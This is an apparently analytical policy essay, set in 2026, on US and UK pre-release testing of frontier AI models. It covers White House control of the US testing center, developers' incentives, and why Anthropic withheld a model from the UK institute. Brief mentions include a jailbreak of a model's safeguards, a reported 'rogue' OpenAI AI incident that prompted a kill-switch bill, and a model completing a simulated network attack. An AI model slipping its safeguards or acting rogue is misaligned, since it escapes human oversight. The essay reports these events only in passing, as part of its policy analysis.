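Trump had meanwhile created another body above all of them. The "Super Intelligence Force" is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A developer with a complaint about a test could now take it to Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton, and it isn't obvious which of them could settle it.

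### What developers could gain or lose from White House control

ABC News reported that some critics worry the White House will alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry. That would be bad for the public, but it wouldn't drive developers away. Lenient testing would put little burden on them, and they could still tell customers that the government had examined their models.

Developers have more to fear from favoritism. In early 2025, Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had power over an office that knew the weaknesses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while Musk owned a company that competed with both. There is no public evidence that anyone at DOGE saw information about those weaknesses. Both companies kept working with the office, which suggests they can tolerate a fair amount of political risk.

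Others told ABC News that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The ban on Claude Fable 5 shows why a developer might want the center to be closer to the president. According to Anthropic, the center later agreed that Fable's original safeguards had been extremely strong. If the center's scientists had been advising the White House on June 12, they might have told officials that Amazon's jailbreak was a minor problem before anyone sent an order, though the officials might have ignored them.

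A developer could also save time by dealing with one office with the authority to decide. Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government was already testing models before finishing its framework, and that the company wanted a "consistent and repeatable" process. He also asked Congress to think carefully about how the center should work with the rest of the government.

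Whether a developer gains from testing depends on what officials do with a bad result. In the earlier example, a developer gained $180 million from learning about a flaw, and a ban would have cost it $2 billion. Suppose the center's scientists mostly keep results to themselves, so that testing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a ban. The developer's expected loss is then $40 million, well below its gain. If White House staff read every result and testing adds 10 points, the expected loss is $200 million, and the developer would do better to refuse the test. If the scientists can persuade officials not to overreact, testing might even make a ban less likely.

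Confidentiality agreements do little to stop officials from using a developer's disclosures for political ends. A developer shares its list of known weaknesses so that scientists can look for worse ones, but a political adviser could use the same list to argue for a ban without leaking anything. The developer would then probably hold back its most sensitive material, as it might after a leak. According to The Next Web, several federal officials have also publicly questioned early access because foreign governments might try to steal the models.

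Tests with political aims would give developers a new reason not to cooperate. The Action Plan directed NIST to check whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It also called for federal contractors to use only language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The second rule is about purchasing, and there is no public sign that NIST's center has graded an American model's politics. Such a grade would not help the developer make the model safer, and a developer that got a bad one could lose federal contracts. A later Democratic president could bring back tests for fairness or misinformation, which some companies would dislike just as much. A developer could protect itself by agreeing only to tests for specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons.

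Finally, the center might become too weak for developers to bother working with it. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reported that the White House did not name the center among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, although that is close to what the center does best. Officials outside the center were also making the important decisions. White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered.

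A developer might choose to send its models directly to the officials who make the decisions. The government would still get early access, so this wouldn't be withdrawal. But the developer might get fewer useful reports back, because an intelligence agency has less reason than the center to spend weeks helping a company fix its product.

Developers seem more likely to reduce what they give the center because it has lost influence than because of political interference. OpenAI and Anthropic have put up with a lot of politics since 2025, but their engineers have little reason to spend launch week helping testers whose report nobody in power will read. The center hasn't reached that point. Developers will take its tests seriously as long as they come just before the government clears a model, as they did with Fable and GPT-5.6.

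### The Congress that takes office in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a law on AI testing needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

Some Republicans are interested in government oversight of AI, including some of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. When the sponsors introduced that bill in July, lawmakers were also proposing an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt a model (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its findings again (Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier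 AI Models*, 2026).

If Congress made testing compulsory, a legal duty would replace voluntary access. The law could also impose a common waiting period, which rivals can't easily arrange among themselves. But it couldn't easily require the weekly meetings, customized versions of models and frank lists of weaknesses that made the 2025 testing so productive. A company that once volunteered all this might start giving testers only what the law required.

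A law could also end government access as a side effect. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private organizations to assess the most powerful models. A developer that had to pay for such an assessment might see the center's test as redundant and drop it, unless the law gave the center a separate role.

Voluntary testing would probably do best under a more modest law that gave the center a secure legal basis, a larger budget and strict rules on who may see developers' secrets. Such a law would make it harder for the White House to take over the center's staff or change its purpose, so Trump might object to it.

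Deadlock would leave the current agreements in place, but Democrats could still change how developers behave. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the center's unpublished test reports are an obvious target. A confidentiality agreement with an agency doesn't generally stop Congress from demanding that agency's records, though the administration would probably resist. A developer that expects such a fight might share less in writing, or ask testers to report their findings by phone.

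Developers that cooperate to prevent a law have more reason to cooperate after the Democratic victory. They would lose this motive if a law passed, or if the deadlock seemed so firm that they stopped worrying about one.

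## Why Anthropic withheld a model from the UK institute in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, alongside Claude Fable 5.1, the more heavily safeguarded version for general use. The following week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before launch, though comparable American organizations had access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time the institute had not received pre-launch access to a major model.

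That isn't quite right, because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before giving it to the institute. ITPro made the narrower claim that Anthropic had never left the institute out before, and even that may be true only of models released since mid-2024.

Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. In its launch post, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

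The institute was still testing other companies' models. That same week it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, and the Cabinet Office cited the test as proof that British testing was continuing. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

### The White House request and its reversal

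A likely reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

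The American official said the White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The June executive order is consistent with that policy, since it lets the government see a model before any other trusted partner. RUSI had called this early access a "preview before the preview" and warned that it would leave every other country waiting.

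Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the story to mean that the institute would not get these models, which would make Opus 5.5 the second model in a month that Anthropic had not shared with it. The request could have prevented the institute from getting them before launch only if officials had made it before the models were released, and it isn't publicly known whether the institute saw any of them in advance.

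On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times wrote in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that American developers could again give the institute early access "without running afoul" of the administration. Butcher (2026) credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the public account of the reversal comes from one newspaper.

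### When the institute's access resumed

The institute had Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by October 23, when it published results for both in its second report on the July accident. That was a lot of work to do in the 12 days after The Telegraph's story, so the institute probably had at least one of the two models before the reversal became public. That would fit a policy of making the British wait, but not a complete ban.

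In December the institute published work on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had launched in November. This is the best evidence that early access resumed. It is not quite proof, because Anthropic could have provided the pre-release version after launch, though it would have had little reason to. If the institute did get the model before launch, Anthropic denied it early access to one or two releases in September and then restored that access for the next Mythos model.

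### Four explanations compared

| Explanation | What we would expect | What fits | What doesn't fit | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pressure, or fear of new export controls | American testers go first, other foreign testers also wait, and access returns when Washington relents | US organizations had Mythos 5.1 and ENISA did not; officials in both countries described a request; access seems to have resumed | The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra the same week | When officials made the request |
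| Anger at the institute's August disclosure | Anthropic cooperates less with the institute in general, but not with other foreign testers | Anthropic launched the model four weeks after the disclosure | Anthropic kept investigating the accident with the institute; ENISA also went without | What Anthropic's executives said in private |
| Worry about the security of the institute's tests | Anthropic holds models back until the institute fixes its tests | Both had paused hacking tests that summer; the institute announced its fixes on October 1 | OpenAI still let it test Astra; biology tests could have gone ahead | The exact dates of Anthropic's pause |
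| A tight schedule or a minor update | All outside testers get little time or none | Mythos 5.1 came 12 weeks after Mythos 5 | US organizations had access | How long they had |

US pressure fits the most facts, but the reported timing is hard to explain. Butcher wrote that the White House gave its order in September and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched the model on September 1, so the institute would have needed it in August to test it before release. Either officials gave the order earlier than Butcher thought, or Anthropic held the model back before anyone formally asked it to.

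OpenAI let the institute test Astra before launch, though it described that access as "limited". This is also hard to explain if officials had asked both companies in August to withhold their models from the British. American testers may already have finished with Astra. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had kept the White House informed about the abilities of its next model since before the export ban on Anthropic's models. If it did the same with Astra, the US review could have ended early enough to leave the institute a short time with it. Or OpenAI may have felt freer than Anthropic to ignore an informal request. RUSI pointed out that a company the government has just labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

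Anthropic may have withheld the model without being asked to. In July, CNBC reported that the US government now had to approve the organizations that got restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. When the export controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Anthropic could easily have assumed that a foreign government's testers needed clearance too, especially since the commerce secretary could bring the controls back.

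eWeek raised a good objection. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organizations, yet the UK institute was able to test it. Why was Mythos 5.1 different? The answer may be that the rules had changed. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 a week after the June order, when officials had not yet written the framework for early government access. By the time of the institute's July tests, Mythos 5 was no longer a new model. Mythos 5.1 was the first Mythos model that Anthropic launched after the White House finished the framework on August 3.

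The August disclosure is a less convincing cause. It was mostly about Mythos 5, so Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to resent it, which could explain why OpenAI still submitted Astra. But resentment can't explain why ENISA, which hadn't embarrassed any developer, also didn't get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also let the institute test the same model for its October report, which would be surprising if it held a grudge.

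The press paid too little attention to security concerns. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests over the summer, and the pause probably covered some of the weeks when testers would have needed Mythos 5.1. The institute wasn't ready to resume most of its own testing until October.

Still, the institute could have run other tests, as it did with Astra. It could also have asked Mythos 5.1 about biology, one of the two areas in which the model had improved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Politico reported that the American official explained the request as a worry about US systems, not British laboratories. The pause probably made it easier for Anthropic to accept the omission, because the institute couldn't have offered its full set of tests that month anyway.

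A tight schedule is the weakest explanation. Mythos 5.1 may have been a modest update, but so was Claude Opus 4.6, and the institute got three working days to test it. A company in a hurry would also have cut the American organizations' testing time.

US pressure was therefore probably the main reason, and the summer's security problems a lesser one. If officials first contacted Anthropic after September 1, there would no longer be reason to think a direct request led it to withhold the model, though it could still have acted out of caution. Only Anthropic and the White House know the date of first contact.

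### Whether American developers are turning protectionist

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider "protectionist" shift among American AI companies, which they saw as aligning themselves with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

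Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, thought they were right to worry. He described the episode as "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relied on the government's testing institute for more than two years was "unserious." He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

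Preston Byrne, a lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that the country might get American software sooner if it censored less. There is no sign that speech rules played any part in the White House's request, and they wouldn't explain why the White House relented a few weeks later, since Britain had not changed them by then.

"Protectionist" seems the wrong word for the companies. They want foreign customers, and Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale the same day it restricted Mythos 5.1. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in June that the limits the government had requested on GPT-5.6 were "not our preferred long term model". The word fits the White House better, although the White House said it aimed to secure American systems first, not to shut allies out permanently.

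The reversal counts against McBride's prediction, at least in the short run. The White House lifted the restriction in October, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, but only after a British minister lobbied for the change. The institute had mostly negotiated access with the companies themselves since 2023, and now it also needed the White House not to object. Officials can impose the restriction again before any launch, and a company that complied once will probably comply again.

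### How this differs from the slow start in 2024

The institute had trouble getting models long before Washington objected. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the developers that had made pledges at the Bletchley Park summit five months earlier still had not given the institute early access to their latest models. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called Anthropic's disclosure of an early test "a rare move". The article appears to describe the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

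The delay in 2024 arose mostly between the companies and the institute. The pledges had no deadlines, the institute was a few months old, and developers had little evidence that its tests were worth the effort. The institute could persuade them by becoming good at testing, and it did so over the next year.

The institute had a strong record by 2026, but the US government's objection to its having access to Mythos 5.1 was not about the quality of its tests. Bloomberg called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In April it had published a test of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

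### What a foreign institute can offer or threaten

Suppose the US center has already tested a model. A second test by the UK institute would cost the developer $20 million, but finding further flaws would be worth $50 million to it, so it would gain $30 million by taking part. Then American officials ask the developer to exclude the UK institute. If ignoring them adds even 2 percentage points to the chance of a $2 billion ban, the expected loss is $40 million, which exceeds the gain, so the developer does better to comply. The UK test would have to be worth more than $60 million to the developer to justify ignoring the request, or more than $220 million if the added risk were 10 points.

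Britain can't easily make a comparable threat. It can criticize a developer in public, but ministers chose not to criticize Anthropic directly, perhaps because they still wanted the next model. The institute can also test a model once it is on sale, and its findings may embarrass the company. But by then the institute has lost the main advantage of early access. It regained access in October, after missing the chance to test the model in the weeks before September 1.

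Anthropic also didn't have to announce anything. The public learned of the omission from a newspaper about a week after the launch, and learned of the White House's request more than two weeks after that. During that time the company could still accurately call itself a partner of the institute, because the two were investigating the July accident together. A restriction that covers one model and one government is hard to protest because the developer can point to its continuing cooperation.

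Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The European Union has partly done this. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office can legally demand information and evaluate general-purpose models, but that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. ENISA got Mythos 5 only after months of talks.

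A British law requiring developers to share their models with the institute would help if a developer were merely unwilling. It would help less if the US government had formally forbidden the developer to share the model, because the company would then have to break one country's law or leave the British market. Most American companies would probably leave that market before they risked prosecution at home. The law might be quite useful if the US government had only made an informal request, because the developer could tell the White House that it was legally required to share the model, which is a stronger justification than valuing the institute's advice.

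Britain could also try to make itself harder to ignore by acting with other countries. In April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to pursue common safety standards in 2027. If these countries accepted one another's test results, a developer could satisfy several governments with one foreign test, and leaving the institute out would annoy all of them. But they would still need access to the models, and nearly all the closed models worth testing before release come from companies that answer to the US government.
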